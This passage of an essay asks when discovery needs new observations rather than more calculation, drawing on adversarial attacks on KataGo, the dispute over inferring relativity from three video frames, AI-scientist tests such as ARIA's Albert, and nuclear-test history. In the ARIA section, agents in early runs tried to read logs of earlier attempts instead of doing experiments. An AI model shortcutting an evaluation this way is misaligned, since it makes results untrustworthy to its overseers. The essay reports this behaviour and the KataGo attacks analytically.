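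Self-play can't be the whole explanation for the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues suspect it because an opponent with identical judgement gives a program little reason to explore. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of the old adversary's games, supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's estimated chance of success was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed in transformer layers. The convolutional network was highly vulnerable even though it was trained without self-play, perhaps because such rings are also rare in human games. These results don't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

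All these results are at least two years old. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, KataGo has since released transformer networks that make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This probably improves ordinary play, but the vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume that a new type of network removes the weakness.

### A discovery without new facts about the world

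Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience. Someone who is certain of the rules must assign probability 1 to everything that follows from them and 0 to everything that contradicts them. The rules determine whether White can capture a given ring by force, so the only coherent probabilities for that claim are 0 and 1. A person who puts it at 1% hasn't finished the calculation. Nobody can avoid leaving such calculations unfinished on the full board, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that optimal play is intractable.

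They discovered that the ring can be captured and that KataGo would allow it. The first fact follows from the rules alone, and the second follows from the rules and KataGo's program, which anyone can download. A perfect learner that had both would have known the result before the first game. KataGo's self-play had rarely produced such positions, so in that sense the attack did require cases from outside its past experience. But a computer could generate those cases without anyone observing anything new about the world.

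One objection is that this distinction makes no difference to a learner with limited computation. Wang and colleagues worked like experimenters instead of deducing their result. They used 2,223 days of processor time, played thousands of games and reported win rates with margins of error. A learner that can't finish a calculation has to treat its answer as uncertain and decide whether the answer is worth the effort, just as the landowner did with her fertiliser trial.

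Calculations can have the same blind spots as data. Suppose a program judges a position by playing random moves to the end many times and counting the wins. If White can win only by playing one particular move out of 100 at each of ten turns, random play will produce that sequence about once in 10^20 games. The program could play a billion games without playing it.

Even trust in a finished calculation depends partly on facts about the world, such as whether the processor worked correctly. Kharma and Schintke put the chance at no more than 2 × 10^(−16) that accidental matches between stored codes made any of their values wrong. A faulty processor is a far more likely source of error, since a few machines in every several thousand have a core that computes wrongly without reporting it. Partly for that reason, they repeated some of their proofs and published their program.

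The objection seems right about how a limited learner should behave from day to day, but the distinction still matters for whether more thinking could replace new data. On the 3×7 board, Kharma and Schintke's program needed 664 billion steps without their theorem about when it can reuse an old proof, and 112 million to reach the same answer with it. The learner with the dial could not have used any theorem to work out the reading at setting 11, because both of its laws fitted everything it knew. A limited learner can therefore ask whether someone with the same information and unlimited computation would still be unsure. If not, a faster computer or a better idea may be enough.

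That person would still be unsure about some questions in Go. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even the best players might need six stones. Shin won 2–1 with two. The rules of Go don't determine how well a particular person plays, so someone had to watch him play to find out. Three games are weak evidence, though. A player with a one-in-four chance in each game would win at least two about 16% of the time, and Shin said he wasn't confident he could win consistently with that handicap.

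## How much physics can be learned from how little data

In his 2008 short story "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, claimed that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal of physics from three frames of video. He wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He pointed out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

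Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked behind Newtonian mechanics.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that the passage was wrong, or at least misleading. titotal took it to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a decently high probability. That is more than Yudkowsky wrote, and much of the dispute comes from the gap between the two claims. A learner can think of a theory without having any evidence for it.

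### What three frames contain

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so a fifteenth of a second passes between the first frame and the third. An apple dropped at the first frame falls

$$\tfrac12 gt^2=\tfrac12\times9.8\times\left(\tfrac1{15}\right)^2\approx0.022\text{ metres}$$

or about 2 cm. If its heights in the three frames are y₀, y₁ and y₂, and Δt is the time between frames, the learner can estimate the apple's acceleration as

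$$a=\frac{y_2-2y_1+y_0}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

Any three heights fit some path of constant acceleration, so the learner needs a fourth frame to begin testing whether the acceleration is constant. titotal accepts that the first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but expects the returns to diminish fast. Once the acceleration looks constant, frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

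General relativity changes Newton's predictions near the Earth's surface by a fraction of about

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2}\approx7\times10^{-10}$$

where M and r are the mass and radius of the Earth and c is the speed of light. Seven parts in 10 billion of a 2 cm fall is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the two theories disagree about the apple's position in the third frame by one 65-millionth of a pixel.

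Averaging over many falls would reduce the random errors, but slowly. If software could locate the apple to a hundredth of a pixel, the learner would need more than 400 billion falls to get the error down to the size of the relativistic effect, and filming them one after another would take about 900 years. Even that many falls wouldn't help, because for a slow fall near the ground the effect acts almost entirely as a slight change in the strength of gravity, which the learner has to estimate from the same falls. Its estimate of g would change by 7 parts in 10 billion, and Newton's theory would fit as well as before.

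### Even Newton's law is hard to find in the video

In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other, so two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart should pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Each apple would accelerate towards the other at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, and in ten seconds would move a little over a nanometre, the width of about 13 hydrogen atoms. (titotal's figures are ten times smaller, apparently because titotal didn't divide by the apple's mass.) titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational pull between the apples.

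A webcam video would therefore show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, and titotal argues that this counts against Newton's law. It is only weak evidence against the law, because a learner that doesn't know how strongly masses attract each other would have to consider many possible strengths. If half of its probability for universal attraction was on strengths that the camera could detect, the video would rule out only that half.

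The learner would still need a reason to attribute the fall to attraction. titotal lists several other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might have some unseen property like electric charge, or they might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Attraction between masses would explain the fall only if an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture were out of view. One commenter on titotal's post answered that this isn't so strange, since any sensible learner will assume that the world extends beyond the frame and, if masses attract one another, will expect large lumps of matter.

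titotal also asks why the learner would choose an inverse-square law over an inverse-cube one. Another commenter replied that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point thins out as the surface of a sphere grows. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering, but asked what evidence the video contained that gravity varies with distance at all. Over a fall of 2 cm, gravity strengthens by about 7 parts in a billion under an inverse-square law and 10 parts in a billion under an inverse-cube law.

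In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects, using heavy lead balls and a delicate twisting balance that he shielded from draughts. titotal argues that nobody makes such an observation by accident, because someone has to build the equipment and remove the other forces.

The accelerating spaceship is an odd rival explanation, though, because general relativity began with it. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. Everything the physicist lets go of appears to fall at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that no local experiment can distinguish acceleration from gravity, which he called the equivalence principle. A learner that noticed it couldn't separate two explanations of the apple's fall could ask whether they were the same explanation. That would give it a way to arrive at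 general relativity as a hypothesis, but still no evidence for it.

### The cost of connecting a law to a camera

Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable law, so it would be considering general relativity before the first frame arrived. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true of that learner whether or not it sees the apple. The claim becomes interesting only if the frames make general relativity one of the learner's most probable theories.

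A large image file can hold little information about gravity. One of titotal's critics argued that a few images would give a learner that used every bit far more data than it needed to find general relativity, since the images hold megabytes and the equations, by the critic's guess, take up less than a kilobyte as a computer program. But as titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera gives little more information than a toy one if the lens cap is on and the room is dark.

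To predict pixels from a law of gravity, the learner's hypothesis must also include a camera, an Earth-sized planet, an apple, and rules that turn all this into an image. A second commenter argued that these rules take far more bits to describe than the law. Solomonoff's method penalizes every bit equally, so the commenter expected it to prefer a more complicated law with a simpler connection to the pixels. The critic replied that a thousand rules, each the size of Newtonian physics, would fit into a few megabytes, and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough.

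Suppose, using invented numbers, that one hypothesis describes only a red patch moving down the screen, faster each time, and takes 2,000 bits to write down. Another describes a physical world with a lamp, an apple and a lens, and takes a million bits. Every bit that the longer hypothesis saves in describing the images doubles its odds, so it overtakes the shorter one after saving 998,000 bits. That is less than 1% of the roughly 149 million bits in three uncompressed frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The longer hypothesis might well save that much by accounting for shadows, reflections and the texture of the apple's skin. So the critic could be right that a perfect learner would very quickly infer a three-dimensional world with solid objects and a light source.

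None of this helps the learner choose between Newton's theory and general relativity. Both need nearly the same description of the lamp, apple and lens to link the law to the camera, so the length of that description cancels out of the odds between them. Both also predict the same pixels, so the odds depend only on how much longer one law's description is than the other's. The learner prefers Newton's theory by about 10⁶⁰ to 1 if general relativity takes 200 bits more, and general relativity by about 1,000 to 1 if it takes 10 bits fewer.

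titotal thinks Newton's law obviously wins, since it takes fewer symbols and is much easier to program. Someone who only wanted to simulate an apple in a room would use neither theory and make everything fall at a constant acceleration. Another commenter objected that this confuses a simple law with an easy calculation. Einstein's field equation is

$$R_{ik}-\tfrac12 g_{ik}R=-\kappa T_{ik}$$

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. That is short, at least for someone to whom curved geometry is as familiar as flat geometry. The flat space of Newton's theory seems to need no description only because we are used to it.

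titotal conceded that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything that Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the constancy of the speed of light, but not for someone who had seen only three pictures. The commenter, who wasn't trying to defend the three-frame claim, agreed that the theory is much more natural once one has evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time without gravity. That seems the right place to leave the dispute about simplicity. The frames leave the matter to the choice of description language, and what would make Einstein's theory the simpler one is other knowledge about the world.

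A better reply to titotal starts from the apple's existence rather than its fall. In a world that obeyed only Newton's laws of motion, there would probably be no chemistry, and so no apples, grass or people. A learner with unlimited computation could work out which laws produce such things. It might infer that light and matter obey special relativity, under which no influence travels faster than light. This conflicts with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. The search for a consistent replacement leads towards general relativity, without the learner needing to see a relativistic correction in the apple's path.

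A learner could in principle infer the laws of physics from a picture, but it would have to assume that the picture shows a real scene and that one consistent set of laws governs everything. titotal's post included pictures of an apple and of grass, and titotal revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. The programs that generated them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A learner that reasoned from apples to relativity would have correctly described the programmers' world but not the one in the picture.

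### Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds

Relativity has a tiny effect on the apple, and the apple soon hits the ground. A planet keeps orbiting, so a small effect can build up.

In Newton's theory, a planet alone with its star retraces the same ellipse forever. In Einstein's, the ellipse slowly turns, and with each orbit the planet's closest point to the star moves forward by an angle of

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

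Here M is the mass of the star, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury the result is 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or about a tenth of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which adds up to about 43 arcseconds. Over that time, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun moves about 9,600 km, roughly twice the planet's diameter. titotal gives the discrepancy as 38 arcseconds, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate, which later measurements raised to 43.

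The gravity of the other planets turns Mercury's orbit by about 530 arcseconds a century, and astronomers had to calculate that effect before they could see from the observations that this figure was left over.

People had watched Mercury since antiquity, so it was not a new regime. The telescope observations that exposed the problem were of the same planet on the same orbit as before. Greater precision and a longer record were enough to distinguish the theories.

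More precise measurements at familiar settings could never have separated Laws A and B on the dial, because the two laws agree exactly at every setting below 10. But suppose the rival to Law A had been y = 1.001x. At setting 10 the two laws differ by 0.01. With noise of 1, the learner would need about 250,000 readings to separate them by five standard errors. With an instrument a hundred times more precise, it would need 25. A precise measurement in a familiar regime can replace a rough one in a new regime, as long as the theories disagree at least slightly in both.

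Theories in physics often agree only approximately. Einstein required his theory to agree with Newton's when gravity is weak and motion is slow, but the difference between them shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. A learner that has both theories can calculate where this small difference adds up. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues suggest in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that physicists have been able to find simple laws because behaviour at one scale of size or energy often depends on only a few features of the others. That has let physicists discover laws one scale at a time, but it also means that observations at one scale contain little information about the laws at the next, just as a falling apple provides little information about relativity.

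### An unseen planet

Astronomers had found the discrepancy but could not yet explain it. Many attributed it to an undiscovered planet close to the Sun, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because in 1846 Le Verrier had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where to find Neptune.

Vulcan could also have had almost any mass and orbit, so the hypothesis could explain almost any discrepancy. Suppose the Vulcan hypothesis spread its probability evenly between 0 and 100 arcseconds, while general relativity predicted 43 with no adjustable parameters. A measurement of 43, with a standard error of 1, would then favour general relativity by about 40 to 1. But someone who started out thinking Vulcan a thousand times more probable would still have believed in the planet. Astronomers searched for Vulcan and never found it.

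Astronomers before Einstein had the data but hadn't thought of the right hypothesis. In the apple case, a learner with a complete list of hypotheses already has the right one on its list and needs more data to identify it.

### What Einstein had to go on

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in data, because Newton's laws were already extremely accurate and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A program that improved its theories by reducing prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added an unseen planet, Vulcan, to Newton's theory instead of trying curved space.

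Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls Einstein's step abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for proposing an explanation of something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and are rapidly mastering deduction, which draws out the consequences of assumptions, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction. Einstein imagined the physical sensation of falling, and a model that has only read text has nothing comparable to draw on. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, where they could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

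Data with no anomaly can still contain evidence for a new theory, though. In Newton's theory an object has two kinds of mass. One determines how strongly gravity pulls on it and the other how strongly it resists acceleration. Objects fall at the same rate because the two are equal. Newton's theory doesn't explain why they are equal, but Einstein's requires it. Newton tested the equality to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million, and Loránd Eötvös to about one in a billion.

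Suppose a physicist thought, before any measurement, that the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass could lie anywhere within one part in a thousand of 1. Finding it equal to 1 within a part in a billion would favour a theory that requires equality over Newton's by about a million to one. If the physicist had already given 10% probability to exact equality, as an extra law added to Newton's, the shift would be only about a factor of ten. Newton's theory made no wrong prediction in either case, but the result counts against it because it would have allowed many others. These were precise measurements of ordinary objects on Earth, so like Mercury's orbit they came from a familiar regime.

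Mistakes in reasoning caused part of the delay after 1907, when Einstein had the idea he called his happiest thought. By Zahavy's account, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1912 and 1913, but rejected what they had because Grossmann wrongly concluded that it didn't reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Einstein spent two more years on the equations they chose instead. By the summer of 1915 he knew that these failed to account for Mercury's orbit or for rotation, and that his arguments for their uniqueness were flawed. He submitted four papers in four weeks that November, giving the correct result for Mercury in the third, on 18 November, and the final equations in the fourth.

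A perfect learner would not have made Grossmann's mistake, and would have noticed at once that the 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit. If its hypothesis class already included general relativity, it would not have needed abduction either, because it could simply have compared the theories it had. Abduction is a problem for reasoners whose hypothesis classes are incomplete, which includes every human and every existing AI system. But Zahavy's evidence that language models can't do it at all is thin. He relies on one historical case and on experiments such as one in which a network predicted orbits without learning Newton's force law. He ran no test of his own, and he accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions.

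Shalyt and colleagues make a similar distinction but set the boundary elsewhere. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles, such as calculus or general relativity. In July 2026 they could name AI contributions of the first two kinds but none of the third. They attribute the gap to a lack of judgement about which new ideas will be worth years of effort, rather than a lack of creativity. Their examples of creative work by AI include an internal OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by Anthropic's Fable. Physicists rarely write down how they choose which ideas to pursue, so models have little to learn this judgement from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong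 by that consensus until it succeeds.

### Models that have never read about relativity

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it succeeded, that would show that the knowledge of 1911 was enough to find the theory.

In the Einstein Test, proposed in 2026, an expert committee would secretly choose a historical breakthrough and collect everything known before it. The AI system could train only on that collection. The testers would then describe the problems scientists faced at the time, and the system would work until it claimed a solution or gave up. To pass, it would have to produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

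The system could also ask for experiments. If an experiment had been possible in that period, a team of experts acting as research assistants would supply the result. Otherwise the system could suggest its own way of doing it, and the team would have it carried out. The experiments that a successful system asked for would show which observations it needed beyond those already on record, and a second attempt with no assistants would show whether it could have succeeded without those extra observations.

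The testers could easily reveal too much in the problem statement. Suppose the physics of 1905 contained a thousand puzzles and the two that mattered were the behaviour of light and of clocks. There are about 500,000 ways to choose two puzzles from a thousand, so a problem statement that mentions only those two supplies about 19 bits of information that nobody had at the time. The proposers recognise this danger and the difficulty of keeping later knowledge out of the training data.

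Michael Hla has built models on old text, and his notes show how hard the second problem is. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which he wrote as mhla, describes a network with 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He trained it further on physics texts from before 1900, filtered to remove anachronisms. He made this separate version because his standard base model includes some data from after 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model underlying his physics reasoning models had extra training on physics texts from before 1905.

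Those five years matter because Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in December 1900, and in 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published the equations for moving observers that became the core of special relativity. A model trained on their papers would have much less left to discover.

A model can also pick up later knowledge after its main training. Hla fine-tuned the second model on 32,489 pairs of questions and answers, and his plan for the pre-1900 version ends with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. If the rewards in such a stage depend on agreement with modern physics, the model will learn some modern physics from them. Rewarding it for picking the right answer from a thousand candidates could teach it up to 10 bits each time, even if the training text contains no modern sentences.

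Failure in these tests would prove little, because the model may be too weak to find relativity even if the record contains enough evidence for it. The model is small by current standards, with 3.29 billion parameters and base training on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A larger model would need more text, and the amount of text from before 1900 is limited.

A later cut-off gives a model more text to learn from but leaves fewer discoveries to test it on. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1930. The model could have read about general relativity, so it can't be used to answer Hassabis's question. Its developers suggest testing such models on things that came after their cut-offs, such as a 1935 helicopter patent, a 1942 patent for xerography (the process behind photocopiers) and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing's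 paper is mathematics and required no new observation, so a perfect learner with the knowledge of 1930 could have produced it. Inventing a photocopier requires knowing how particular materials respond to light and static electricity, and a learner with no record of such measurements might have to make them.

### Five worlds with unfamiliar laws

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another kind of test, without old texts, in which an AI system investigates an artificial world with hidden laws. If AI systems could find simple theories in artificial worlds but not in the real one, that would suggest the remaining laws of physics are too complicated to find or too hard to test.

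Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had already tried something similar. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a program that uses a language model to run experiments in five simulated worlds. The worlds are loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five rules that differ completely from Earth's. According to ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built Albert to find out whether models can infer new rules or only variations on rules they have already encountered.

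Albert divides the work among several copies of the model. An "explorer" makes the first observations with the three to six instruments each world provides. A "theorist" proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, and an experiment for each. A "director" picks a hypothesis to test, and a "technician" runs the experiment. When the records grow too long, a "chronicler" condenses them. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

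Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and every model ARIA tried missed some of the same rules. If every world had five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of 25. ARIA saw a large improvement over the previous six months, and both companies have released newer models since.

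These results are probably better evidence of discovery than a good score on a physics exam, because the models can't have memorised rules that ARIA invented and kept secret. But the scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model had an even chance of finding each of five rules in any run, it would find 2.5 on average, but the best of three runs would average 3.4. ARIA also didn't penalise false rules, so a model that submitted five true rules and 45 false ones would have got full marks. The scoring was stricter about partly right rules, which earned nothing.

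GPT and Gemini models also judged the submitted theories. ARIA reports that the scores so far haven't depended on which model judged, and that people checked many of the scores. Outsiders can't check the scores, because ARIA is keeping the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data. In some early runs, Albert's agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing new experiments. ARIA has since isolated the runs from one another.

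In a second task, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best material it could find. The maximum quality was 100, and every experiment led to a deduction. Like the landowner with her ten fields, Albert had to decide when another trial was no longer worthwhile. ARIA let some versions of Albert write their own programs, which could include optimisation software, or keep notes on good strategies between runs. It compared the versions over 50 runs each. Neither addition automatically helped much. Some of the programs were useful, but others led to long debugging sessions.

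ARIA doesn't report any run in which Albert had to propose the rules without experimenting, so the results don't show how much the experiments contributed. The names of the instruments might hint at some of the rules, since a world with a thermometer and a magnet probably has rules about heat and magnetism. Giving a model only the instructions and the list of instruments would show how many rules it could guess. The number would presumably be low, because ARIA's rules are so unlike those on Earth, but nobody has measured it.

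A different comparison would give one model the full record of another model's experiments and let it run none of its own. If it found as many rules as the experimenter, choosing the experiments gave no advantage beyond the data they produced. If it found more, the experimenter had missed rules that better reasoning could have found in the same data.

Because ARIA wrote the worlds, it could switch off a rule that no model had found, repeat every experiment Albert had made, and compare the results. If they were the same with and without the rule, nobody could have found it from Albert's records. If they differed by more than the noise, Albert had already made an observation that distinguished the two cases but had failed to understand it.

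## Two questions about nuclear tests: one settled by calculation, one by the explosion

Nobody can switch off a law of nature the way ARIA can switch off a rule in a world it wrote. To study a real discovery, people have to look up what scientists had measured beforehand and ask what the scientists could have worked out from those measurements. Good records exist for two questions that American physicists faced when they tested nuclear weapons: whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and how large one particular explosion would be.

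### Could an explosion ignite the air?

The first question was whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised it in 1942 at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). A nuclear explosion heats the air around it. If the air got hot enough, its nitrogen nuclei could fuse and release more energy, which would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the world. This was a known unknown, but the physicists couldn't safely test it by setting off a bomb, because nobody would have survived if the atmosphere had ignited.

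Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, estimated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945, three months after the first test, Edward Teller wrote that the risk had been greater for that bomb than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts.

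Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. The average gain per nitrogen nucleus, per unit of time, is

$$\tfrac12\,n\,\sigma\,v\,Q$$

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, v is their typical speed relative to one another, and Q is the energy each fusion releases. The cross section σ is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns, each equal to 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The factor of ½ is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

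The losses come mainly from electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and give it off as X-rays when they swerve past the nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, a patch of hot air can only cool.

Since nobody knew σ, Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse, which gives a σ of about 2 barns. They also assumed that every fusion releases 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles), although many would release less. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure.

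Even so, the calculated losses were always larger than the gains. The forum essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, which works through the report, gives the ratio of losses to gains as thousands to one at lower temperatures and 1.6 at its smallest, which occurs at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

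A ratio of 1.6 is a thin margin, because the gains are proportional to σ and a true value of 3.2 barns would have eliminated it. But the air would also have to be that hot over a large volume. Helium nuclei would carry off much of the energy from fusion, and they travel about 57 metres through air, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose that energy to its surroundings. By a rough calculation, the nitrogen nuclei in a sphere of that 57-metre radius, at 10 MeV, hold about 20,000 megatons of energy (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The first bomb released 0.02 megatons, and only about 1% of that would have been in a usable form. The essay estimates that the bomb fell short by about eight orders of magnitude.

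Konopinski and his colleagues expected that, even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, hot electrons would lose so much extra energy to light that a chain reaction in air would be impossible. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes this sentence from their report's abstract. Wiescher and Langanke nevertheless take the abstract to leave the danger open for much larger bombs, because the preceding sentence rules out the necessary temperatures only for the bombs then under consideration.

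### What the physicists already had

None of the numbers in this calculation came from air at billions of degrees. Physicists calculated the energy of each fusion from the masses of the nuclei, which they had measured in laboratories. They had also measured how far helium nuclei travel in air and how often neutrons react with nitrogen.

The weakest step was treating the size of a nucleus as a limit on σ, because the limit doesn't hold for every particle. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) gives the cross section of lithium-6 for slow neutrons as 938 barns, thousands of times the geometric size of the nucleus. Quantum theory explains this, because a slow neutron acts as a wave much larger than a nucleus, whereas nitrogen nuclei at 10 MeV have wavelengths much smaller than themselves. Physicists knew that theory well by 1942, so a perfect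 learner with the data of the day could have justified the limit for nitrogen. It could then have answered the question before anyone built a bomb, without knowing σ, because it only needed to know that σ was too small.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured σ in the early 1950s, with an accelerator built for this kind of reaction. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who measured it, noted that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data was for. The values were smaller than the 1946 report had assumed. The forum essay says that σ probably never exceeds 1 barn, which would raise the smallest ratio from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

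Measuring σ could not remove every doubt. Konopinski and his colleagues ended their report by admitting a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could keep going in the atmosphere, and they called for further work. They didn't put a probability on this catch-all hypothesis. In March 1946, before the first underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman similarly warned that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what might happen when people push far into new territory. That same month Bethe (1946), in an article for the public about chain reactions in air and water, called the concern "very well taken" and in need of detailed study.

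Later calculations have shrunk the catch-all. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what a self-spreading nuclear explosion would need and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one. They calculated that one could occur in an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as ours, if a bomb of 20 million megatons started it.

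### Fifteen megatons

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives a best guess of 6 and a range of 4 to 8. By the Archive's figures, the explosion was 2.5 times the best guess and almost twice the most the designers had thought possible.

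Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated people on nearby islands, American servicemen taking part in the tests, and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler. Within about a week, American officials had organised a secret medical study of the exposed islanders. Rongelap, an atoll hit especially hard, had no inhabitants in 2021. Public anger about the test contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

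The usual explanation is that the designers made a confident error about lithium. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. Fast neutrons can also split lithium-7 and produce tritium, and the extra tritium made the explosion larger. On this account, nobody suspected the error until the bomb went off.

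Physicists had good reason to suspect it, though. Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos, who traced the early measurements, write that there was little interest before 1953 in how lithium reacts with the relevant neutrons, which carry about 14 MeV, because few sources of them existed. But by 1954 physicists knew that a lithium-7 nucleus with enough extra energy can decay into tritium. Bates and Chadwick think this should have led them to expect that fast neutrons would produce tritium from lithium-7.

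The first measurement was published on March 1, 1954, the day of the test. G. M. Frye of Los Alamos estimated the cross section for producing tritium at 0.05 barns. That is six or seven times too small, but he had looked at only one of the ways tritium can be produced. By July, his colleague R. G. Thomas had analysed mostly existing data and arrived at 0.325 ± 0.075 barns. The modern value is 0.302 barns.

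Since Thomas relied mostly on existing data, a perfect learner could probably have made a similar estimate before the test. Bates and Chadwick don't name anyone who warned that lithium-7 might raise the yield. But a 1953 Los Alamos report covered how 14 MeV neutrons interact with both kinds of lithium, so somebody there thought the subject worth studying. If lithium-7 was the cause, calculation could also have settled, or nearly settled, the question of Bravo's yield.

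### An explanation that may be wrong

Bates and Chadwick also argue that lithium-7 was not the cause. When Los Alamos simulated the test with its modern computer codes, reactions with lithium-7 didn't contribute much to the yield. They asked Livermore for an independent check, and Peter Rambo got similar results with that laboratory's codes.

Outsiders can't easily verify this, because the published paper gives none of the numbers from these calculations. Still, the people who ran them had access to the design, and physicists now know the lithium-7 cross section well. The calculations therefore seem better evidence than the older accounts, which rest partly on what participants such as Harold Agnew said later. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause lies in the equations of state, which give the pressure of a material at each density and temperature, but they add that the reason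 may never be fully understood.

The explosion showed that the forecast was wrong, but not why. If the range of 4 to 8 megatons meant two standard deviations either side of 6, a yield of 15 was nine standard deviations too high, and nobody could keep believing the forecast. But the total yield alone couldn't identify the faulty assumption. Someone without modern codes could have attributed the extra 9 megatons to lithium-7, a poor equation of state or a crude approximation. When the estimated cross section then rose more than sixfold in four months, lithium-7 must have seemed the obvious explanation. The learner that kept some probability for a catch-all was in the same position after its reading at setting 11.

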